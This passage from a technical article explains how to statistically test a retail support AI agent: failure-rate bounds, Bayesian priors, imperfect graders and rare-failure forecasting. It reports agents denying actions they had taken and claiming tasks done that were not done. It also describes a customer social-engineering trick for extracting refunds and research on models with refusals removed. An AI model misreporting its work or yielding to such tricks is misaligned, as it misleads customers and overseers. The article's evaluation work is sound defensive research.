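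The retailer can avoid this by dividing the 5 percent risk among its attempts beforehand. If it allows a 2.5 percent chance of a wrong pass on the first attempt, 1.25 percent on the second, and keeps halving the chance for each later attempt, the total never exceeds 5 percent. For a limit of 1 percent, the first attempt then needs 368 clean conversations, the second 437 and the third 505. The 5 percent cap holds whether the fixes help, do nothing or make the agent worse.

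If the agent stays the same during the test, the tester can check the result after every conversation, using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the Second World War. The retailer picks two failure rates, its limit of 5 percent and a rate it hopes for, say 2 percent. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The agent passes when the score reaches 20.

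If the true failure rate is 5 percent, gains and losses cancel out on average, so the expected score stays at 1 and the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test lasts. An agent with no failures passes after 97 conversations, and each failure adds about 30. An agent that fails 2 percent of the time needs about 250 on average. The retailer has to decide when to give up, but giving up can only make a wrong pass less likely.

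Once an agent is repaired, neither method counts the conversations it held before the repair. Engineers testing safety-critical software are commonly required to find and remove the fault behind any failure, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. But a repair can introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. This applies strongly to language models, since a new sentence in an agent's instructions can change its answers on any subject.

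### Rates too low to test

Kaur also works out a rate below which testing stops being useful. If a company can afford at most $N$ test prompts, even a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower of the two rates unless the higher one is at least

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{0.5\,N}$$

For 100,000 prompts, this is about 1.4 in 100,000. The retailer's limit for unauthorised refunds is lower, so with a budget of that many prompts, Kaur would advise the retailer to stop enlarging the test and look for other evidence.

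Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. That is about one failure in ten billion hours, so 10,000 copies running day and night would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

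Removing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the curve held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

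Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. If the program runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 598 clean conversations, the retailer therefore has an even chance that the next 598, about two hours of customer traffic, will also be clean.

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the zero-failure formula, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A few million miles would be enough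 for injuries and crashes, because they are far more common.

Estimating a rate takes much more testing than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to cause about 96 deaths for their death rate to be known to within 20 percent, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By the same rule, the retailer would need about 19,000 conversations to measure a 0.5 percent rate of policy errors that precisely. A release decision requires only an upper bound, so the retailer doesn't need that many.

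A support agent is much easier to test than an aircraft or a car. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test, and test conversations can run in parallel at any hour. If each costs ten cents, the retailer's 300,000 conversations would cost $30,000, so Kaur's limit of 100,000 is set by budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. They had meant only to show how much testing each claim requires, but readers often thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

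They add that even when simulation makes it easy to run enough conversations, the test environment and the judgement of each result may not be trustworthy. A person who spent two minutes on each of the retailer's 300,000 transcripts would need 10,000 hours to check them all. An automatic grader that was wrong once in 10,000 conversations would still give 30 wrong verdicts, in a test that allows no failures. When testing for the rarest failures, the retailer could therefore run enough conversations and still be unable to trust the result.

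### Counting what the company already knows

All these calculations use only the test results, not anything already known about the agent. The 95 percent confidence describes the reliability of the test method, not the probability that this agent is within the limit. Bayesian statistics can provide that probability, but the assessor must first state a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

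The choice of prior matters a great deal when failures are rare, but hardly at all when testers have plenty of data. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the retailer would need 58 clean conversations for its 5 percent limit instead of 59. A prior that favours very low rates can cut the number sharply, but an assessor may choose its exact shape merely for convenience.

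Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the worst result. When a test is clean, the worst prior puts the good systems exactly at the goal and all the others just above the limit $p$, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. To reach 95 percent probability, which is odds of 19 to 1, the test must have

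$$n = \frac{\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)}$$

clean trials. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's example. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

For unauthorised refunds and disclosures, the retailer's limit is 1 in 100,000, and a goal a hundred times better would be 1 in 10 million. The formula then gives:

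| Prior probability that the agent meets the goal | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0 |
| 90 percent | 75,000 |
| 80 percent | 157,000 |
| 50 percent | 297,000 |
| 10 percent | 519,000 |

An assessor who gives the agent a 50 percent chance of meeting the goal before testing still needs almost all of the original 300,000 conversations. Starting at 90 percent requires far fewer because the test only has to raise the probability from 90 to 95 percent. If the retailer assumes 90 percent when its evidence justifies only 50 percent, the probability after 75,000 clean conversations is 68 percent, not 95. The smaller test is therefore justified only if evidence supports the 90 percent starting figure.

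The supplier's record with earlier agents could in principle give the retailer its 90 percent, but the successes would be hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of $m$ earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is $(m+1)/(m+2)$. Eight successes in eight projects would give 90 percent. But a success here means an agent that makes an unauthorised refund or disclosure in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, and showing that for one earlier agent would take about 30 million conversations without either failure. The earlier agents would also have to resemble the new one closely, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

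A failure in testing can undermine even a strong prior, because an agent that meets the goal is very unlikely to fail. In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, the cars cause 43 deaths during testing. Even with the 90 percent prior, the conservative method then requires 79 billion miles, about 16 times as many as the classical calculation requires.

The method can give an updated system some credit for the old version's results. Suppose the cars have driven the 69 million miles and the manufacturer then changes their software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more driving is needed. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than the original test, because the assessor no longer has a 90 percent prior for the version on the road. So the retailer can carry old results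 over to a new model or new instructions only if it is almost sure that the change did no harm.

A cautious analysis can still mislead if it uses the wrong prior or crude records. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so the retailer can't reuse its prior for "the rate is below 1 in 100,000" to assess "there will be no unauthorised refund next month". In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if the log doesn't distinguish the two, even a cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. A retailer that logs only "wrong refund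 decision" has the same problem, because the log doesn't show whether the agent refused a customer who was owed money or paid one who wasn't.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may not be independent and the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean results accumulate. A very long run without failures is also what one would expect if the conversations were near-copies of each other and the agent happened to handle that one kind well.

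A strong prior is most convincing when it comes from a part of the product that engineers can check by other means. Zhao and colleagues base their optimistic example on simple safety systems that work without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. The retailer could put an ordinary program between the agent and the payment system to block any refund that doesn't go to the card used for the order. Engineers can inspect that program line by line, which they can't do with a language model.

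Such a program also reduces the number of trials needed from 300,000 to about 4,100. If the agent attempts an unauthorised refund in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, and the program lets through at most 1 such attempt in 100, then at most 1 conversation in 100,000 ends in an unauthorised refund. To show both, with a 2.5 percent risk of error for each, the retailer needs 3,688 conversations in which the agent attempts no such refund and 368 attempts that the program blocks.

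The 368 attempts are hard to get. An agent good enough to pass the first part will hardly ever make one, so the testers have to invent them, and the agent's real mistakes may be harder to catch than invented ones. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect this, which is that separately written programs doing the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A case that confuses the agent is therefore more likely than most to get past the check. The check also does nothing about disclosures of customer data, which need a separate safeguard.

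## When the grader is wrong

Finding no failures in 598 test conversations proves nothing if the grader missed the failures in them. The grader can be a program that checks the final state of the company's records, a language model that checks the conversation against written criteria, or a person. Each misses different failures, so the retailer may need a different grader for each severity class. It also has to measure how often each grader is wrong.

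### What each kind of grader can detect

A program that compares the final database with the correct one catches a refund to the wrong card, however well the agent describes it. It also catches some policy breaches. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that on τ²-bench, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task counts as failed. But the program can't detect that the agent misquoted a rule, or that it paid a correct refund without checking the customer's identity.

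Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such failures in conversations that τ-bench had marked as successes. They had GPT-5 check whether the agent had followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. Depending on the agent, 27 to 78 percent of the successes broke at least one of these requirements. Counting these as failures lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate on retail tasks from 68 to 16 percent, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model it had beaten on the database check alone. The researchers read all 131 airline conversations that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94 percent of them, but this doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

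A language model can judge wording and policy, but if it reads only the messages, it has to rely on the agent's account of its own actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, found violations in 287 conversations. In 26 percent of these, two model graders agreed that the agent had denied the action it had just taken, so a grader reading only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal. After the action, the scripted customer's next message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denial.

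*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends model graders that check the database and other records themselves. But extra evidence doesn't always help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a model grader that read only transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations, and it missed the same 12 when it also received the server's complete logs. *Claw-Eval* uses a program for every criterion that its developers could write as a rule, and a model only for the rest.

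The grader's instructions also affect which faults it catches. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply flagged the runs with these unchanged replies 69 percentage points more often than the clean originals. When told to check each step, it flagged them 100 points more often.

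People can judge the service as a customer would, but they miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reviewer had overlooked. Reviewers miss more when transcripts are long. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found in small, informal trials on coding sessions that a model agreed with human reviewers at least as often as the reviewers agreed with one another.

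### Database checks and customers' ratings

A conversation that passes the database check may still leave the customer dissatisfied. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran τ-bench with real people as the customers and asked them afterwards how it had gone. They judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

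Some of this disagreement is expected. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids has no reason to complain, and the survey listed requests that policy ruled out as a kind of "no", even if the agent had explained the rule correctly. The retailer can use the database to count unauthorised refunds, but it needs people's ratings to count unhelpful answers. A model is a poor substitute for those people. GPT-5.1 gave the same conversations much higher ratings than the participants did for human-likeness and willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success.

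### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes. Suppose the retailer's agent misstates policy in 0.5 percent of conversations, exactly the limit, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. In 10,000 conversations, the results would be roughly:

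| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 conversations with a wrong statement | 45 | 5 |
| 9,950 good conversations | 100 | 9,850 |

The grader flags 1.4 percent of conversations, nearly three times the true failure rate, and only 31 percent of the conversations it flags are real failures. Good conversations outnumber failures by so much that a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

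Published evaluations often report the rate at which a grader agrees with people, but a high rate can hide such errors. Here, a grader that passed everything would be right 99.5 percent of the time and catch no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model and a program that checked whether agents' records supported their answers agreed on 77.6 percent of runs, but kappa was only 0.09. The two reviewers in the food-ordering study agreed on 90 percent, with a kappa of 0.61.

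*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared model graders with the database state on τ²-bench. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations, the agent told the customer that it had done something it hadn't. The paper tested whether five models, using several prompts, could distinguish these false successes from real ones. Across pairs of one false and one real success, no grader gave the false one the more suspicious score more than 65% of the time, even with a full description of the task. Guessing would achieve 50%. Confident wording misled the graders, and they rated honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success.

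A simple program that Advani trained on the words in labelled conversations did better than the models. When each method flagged 10 percent of conversations, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best model caught 13 percent. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it became much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or vice versa. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

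Sometimes the fault lies in how a company uses the grader. The food-ordering agent had a built-in model grader that caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another. Zhang and colleagues found that the grader had written 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, but its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". Neither the notes nor the scores affected the release decision, because the developers had never connected the scores to the pass-or-fail result.

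### Correcting the count

If the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can work back from the flags to the failure rate. Write $f$ for the share of conversations flagged, $s_1$ for sensitivity and $s_0$ for specificity. The flags are the failures caught plus the false alarms, so $f = s_1p + (1-s_0)(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

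$$\hat p = \frac{f-(1-s_0)}{s_1+s_0-1}$$

In the example, $(0.01445 - 0.01)/0.89$ recovers the true rate of 0.5 percent. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

In practice, the retailer has to estimate $s_1$ and $s_0$ from conversations that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry that uncertainty into the result. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the one-sided upper bound is

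$$\hat p+\frac{1.645}{J}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}+\hat p^2\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test conversations, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of good and failed conversations in the human-graded sample. With 10,000 test conversations, 1,000 good ones and 100 failures, the upper bound is 1.12 percent. Running unlimited test conversations would lower it only to 1.08 percent, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. The estimate of 1 percent rests on just 10 false alarms in the sample of good conversations.

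Lee and colleagues also work out when it is better to ignore the model and have people grade a random sample. By their formula, the retailer's grader is worth combining with human verdicts only if the failure rate is above about 1.4 percent. The rate for unhelpful answers is 3.9 percent, so each human verdict combined with the grader would be worth more than two without it. For policy errors, the retailer would learn more by having people grade the conversations directly.

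### Having a person check every flag

If a person checks every flag, false alarms no longer distort the count, but missed failures still do. Each conversation then produces a confirmed failure with probability $s_1p$ instead of $p$, so after $n$ conversations with no confirmed failure, the upper bound is about $3/(s_1n)$ instead of $3/n$. At 90 percent sensitivity, the retailer needs 665 conversations instead of 598, and a person reads only the seven or so that the grader flags. At 22 percent, the share of recurring problems that the food-ordering grader caught in its better batch, the retailer would need about 2,700, and no number would be enough if the grader caught nothing.

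The sensitivity is also uncertain. If the grader caught 90 of 100 known failures, its true sensitivity could be as low as 82 percent. Allowing a 2.5 percent risk of error for the sensitivity and another 2.5 percent for the test raises the requirement to 894 conversations. The table shows how many transcripts people would have to read for an agent that never fails:

| Method | Limit of 0.5 percent | Limit of 1 in 100,000 |
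|---|---|---|
| People grade every conversation | 598 | 300,000 |
| People grade a sample of good conversations to correct the model's count | 1,350 | 340 million |
| People check every flag and 100 known failures | 110 | 4,600 |

The second row shows how false alarms limit what the retailer can prove without checking flags. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, it would have to know a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within about 1 in 100,000. A small sample gives a far less precise estimate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. It wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent.

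Checking whether the grader flags failures needs a much smaller labelled sample. If the grader caught 18 of 20 known failures instead of 90 of 100, the retailer would need 1,079 test conversations instead of 894, and extra conversations are easy to run. Finding 20 failures is harder. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, people would have to read about 4,000 conversations, so testers will usually plant failures, as Mohammadi did.

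The grader should also receive the clean version of each planted failure. One of Mohammadi's graders received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faults that didn't alter the reply, although it had no way of detecting them, and it flagged the clean versions just as often. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, so people should read some unflagged conversations to look for kinds of failure that nobody planted.

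### Comparing two versions with the same grader

A company that only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one can use the same imperfect grader for both if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each version. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by $J$, so it is too small but has the right sign.

The grader's error rates can change when the agent changes, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a new version makes policy errors in 0.2 percent of conversations instead of 0.5 percent, but its longer replies raise the grader's false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent. The share of conversations flagged rises from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, so the retailer rejects the better version.

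Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that the errors of recent graders, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, depended on which agent they were grading. This was true of all four graders on τ-bench conversations from two agents. One grader reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a habit that the database check does not cover, though the habit may have deserved a penalty. In a larger test on coding agents, the graders accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents, which makes upgrades look better than they are.

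Correcting both versions' scores with error rates measured on the old version can make the comparison less accurate, because dividing by $J$ magnifies the effect of any change in those rates. In Li's coding comparisons, this correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The grader's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

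Using the same grader for both versions is therefore enough when the true difference, multiplied by $J$, is larger than the shift in flags caused by changes in the grader's error rates. This is plausible when a new version is much better but replies in the same style, though the retailer can confirm it only by having people grade samples from both versions. Li recommends that people grade both versions on the same tasks. With 80 such tasks, adding the model's verdicts to the human grades reduced the uncertainty by only 5 percent.

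## Failures too rare to appear in the test

An agent that makes an unauthorised refund in 1 conversation in 100,000 will make about two a month at the retailer, but a test of 3,000 conversations has a 97 percent chance of finding none. After a test that finds none, the agent could still be making 200 a month. Showing that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without an unauthorised refund. A company that can't run or grade that many can try to estimate the rate from a smaller test, or change the product so that the failure can't happen.

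### Measuring how close the agent came to failing

A pass-or-fail mark doesn't show how likely the system was to fail. An agent that correctly refuses a refund may have had a 1 in 100 chance of paying it, or a 1 in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Anthropic, uses these chances to forecast rare failures. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that a single reply to the request shows the unwanted behaviour.

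For $n$ live requests with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the worst-query risk is the largest of them, $\max_i p_i$. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one request leads to the behaviour when the model answers each request once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The combined risk can be high even when each request carries little risk. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

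A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by running the same request many times and counting the failures. If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in one particular bad reply, which takes less computation. Jones and colleagues mostly used this second method, although it misses the same bad answer in different words.

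### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of 1 in 100,000 has a score of −2.44, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93, and one half has 0.37. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

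$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. The highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three distributions, whatever the values measure. For one of the three, the Gumbel distribution,

$$S(\psi) = 1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set its position and spread. For high scores this is approximately $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$, and its logarithm is a straight line. Jones and colleagues have no proof that language models' scores behave this way. They argue from an analogy with the regular improvement of models during training, and then check the forecasts.

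Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 requests and measures the probability that each leads to an unauthorised refund. These are the ten highest, with invented figures:

| Rank $i$ | Unauthorised refunds per 100,000 replies | Score $\psi$ | $\ln(i/1{,}001)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1.93 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 40 | −2.06 | −6.22 |
| 3 | 20 | −2.14 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 15 | −2.18 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 10 | −2.22 | −5.30 |
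| 6 | 8 | −2.24 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 6 | −2.27 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 5 | −2.29 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 4 | −2.32 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 3 | −2.34 | −4.61 |

The last column estimates $\ln S$, on the reasoning that about $i$ in 1,001 requests are at least as risky as the one at rank $i$. An ordinary least-squares fit through the ten points gives $a = -5.746$ and $b = -18.04$. The riskiest of $n$ requests should have a score that about one request in $n$ exceeds, so the retailer sets $S$ to $1/n$ and solves for the score:

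$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

For a month's 200,000 requests, the score is −1.015, which converts back to a probability of 6.3 percent using $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$. By this forecast, the riskiest request of the month would cause an unauthorised refund about one time in sixteen, although no test request had a chance above one in a thousand.

The method forecasts the aggregate risk by using the line for the riskiest thousandth of requests and the test results for the rest. In this example, the forecast is about 1.2 unauthorised refunds a month and a 70 percent chance of at least one. If the retailer had run each test request once, it would have had a 99.8 percent chance of seeing no failures.

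The forecast for the riskiest live request depends heavily on a few numbers. If the riskiest test request had caused 50 unauthorised refunds per 100,000 replies instead of 100, the forecast would have been 3.6 percent, not 6.3 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by a language model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk for up to 90,000, on two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training. Eighty-six percent of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

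Across all combinations of test size and live volume, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Jones and colleagues report that larger tests reduced the error. For 10,000 live requests, the average error fell from 2.2 powers of ten with 100 test requests to 1.3 with 1,000.

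A simpler method, the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests largely determine its forecast for the riskiest ones. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method. The straight-line method's lower rate is a real advantage because underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in a release decision.

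In a test closer to ordinary use, the researchers varied the instructions companies give a model, such as its role and personality. They forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

A forecast of 1.2 unauthorised refunds a month is within the retailer's limit of two but can't justify release. Forecasts of aggregate risk in the misuse experiments were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 20. If the retailer's forecast were an underestimate of that size, the actual number would be 24 a month. A forecast of 50 a month would be more useful, because it would give the retailer a reason to hold the agent back before anyone had seen it fail.

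The straight line overestimates more often than it underestimates because the method has a built-in bias, according to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this bias to the last column of the table. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that 1 request in 1,001 would reach. The true figure varies from test to test, and its average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800. The method therefore usually overestimates how common high scores are, and the line rises too far.

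Assigning the shares differently can remove this bias, but the line can also be the wrong shape. If the true curve bends upwards beyond the tested requests, the forecast will be too low.

### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Measuring how likely a request is to elicit a rare failure takes many repeated runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a reliable estimate of a 1 in 100,000 probability may take about a million replies to a single request. Several research groups have tried to reduce that number.

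An early attempt, the Alignment Research Center's 2024 paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, estimated how often very small models would produce a particular token when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing. Importance sampling worked best. It draws from a different distribution that makes the event common, then corrects for the change. The other approach fitted a curve to the model's internal values and extended it to the rare event. It was less accurate, but unlike importance sampling, it doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure.

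Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole replies. They made a less safe version of a model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance with harmful requests. They then drew $k$ replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from that version and estimated the original model's failure probability as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

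where $P$ is the probability that the original model would write the reply, $Q$ the probability that the less safe version would, and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the original model writes a certain bad reply once in 50,000 times and the less safe version writes it one time in five. Among 1,000 replies from the less safe version, about 200 will be that reply. Each counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 200 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is correct.

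The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to get matching results, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The same paper has evidence that such small probabilities matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

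Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the less safe version rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. Most estimates will then leave out that kind of failure, and the few that include it will give it a very large weight. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the less safe version to make many kinds of failing reply more likely by similar factors. For some events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They tested it on events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

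Liu and colleagues' method uses no second model. It pauses a batch of replies partway through, copies those that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others. It adjusts each reply's weight so that the final estimate is still correct on average.

The largest reported reduction in test runs for realistic harmful requests is a factor of 30, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). Pernice and Aranguri blended the small open model Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with a version whose refusals had been removed, and measured how often the blends obeyed a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. The factor of 30 is for a narrower task than estimating a failure rate. Among requests the model had refused 100 times in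 a row, the researchers had to distinguish those it would obey at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. They tested one model, and they warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

A retailer that rents its model usually can't use these methods, because they need the model's weights, internal activations or token probabilities. Its supplier could use them, but the experiments dealt mainly with single replies. An unauthorised refund may result from ten messages and four database lookups, and nobody has yet shown similar savings on such conversations.

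### When the test lacks a kind of request that customers send

To use any of these estimates to forecast failures in live service, the retailer has to assume that its test and live requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues explicitly make this assumption and did not study what happens when it is false.

Even when the assumption behind the forecast is true, a small test may by chance contain no example of a rare and dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a model that had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line fitted to its results described only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast tended to be too low.

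They also tested eleven models on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in a public collection, and forecast how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, so it is risky to rely on the method's usual tendency to overestimate. One possible reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues had a model write their misuse requests from a single template, whereas real users' prompts are more varied.

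Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60, but they tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

A larger test can catch more of the rare requests that already exist, but not those that customers invent after release. Suppose a tip spreads online that the agent often grants a refund if the customer says a human colleague has already approved it. If one customer in a thousand tries this and it works 30 percent of the time, 200 attempts a month will produce 60 unauthorised refunds, compared with a forecast of 1.2. Testing ten times as many requests from before the tip would have barely changed that forecast. Even if only one customer in 30,000 tried the trick, it would produce enough unauthorised refunds to reach the retailer's limit.

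In the password experiment, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment contained the other families.

### Failures to exclude by design

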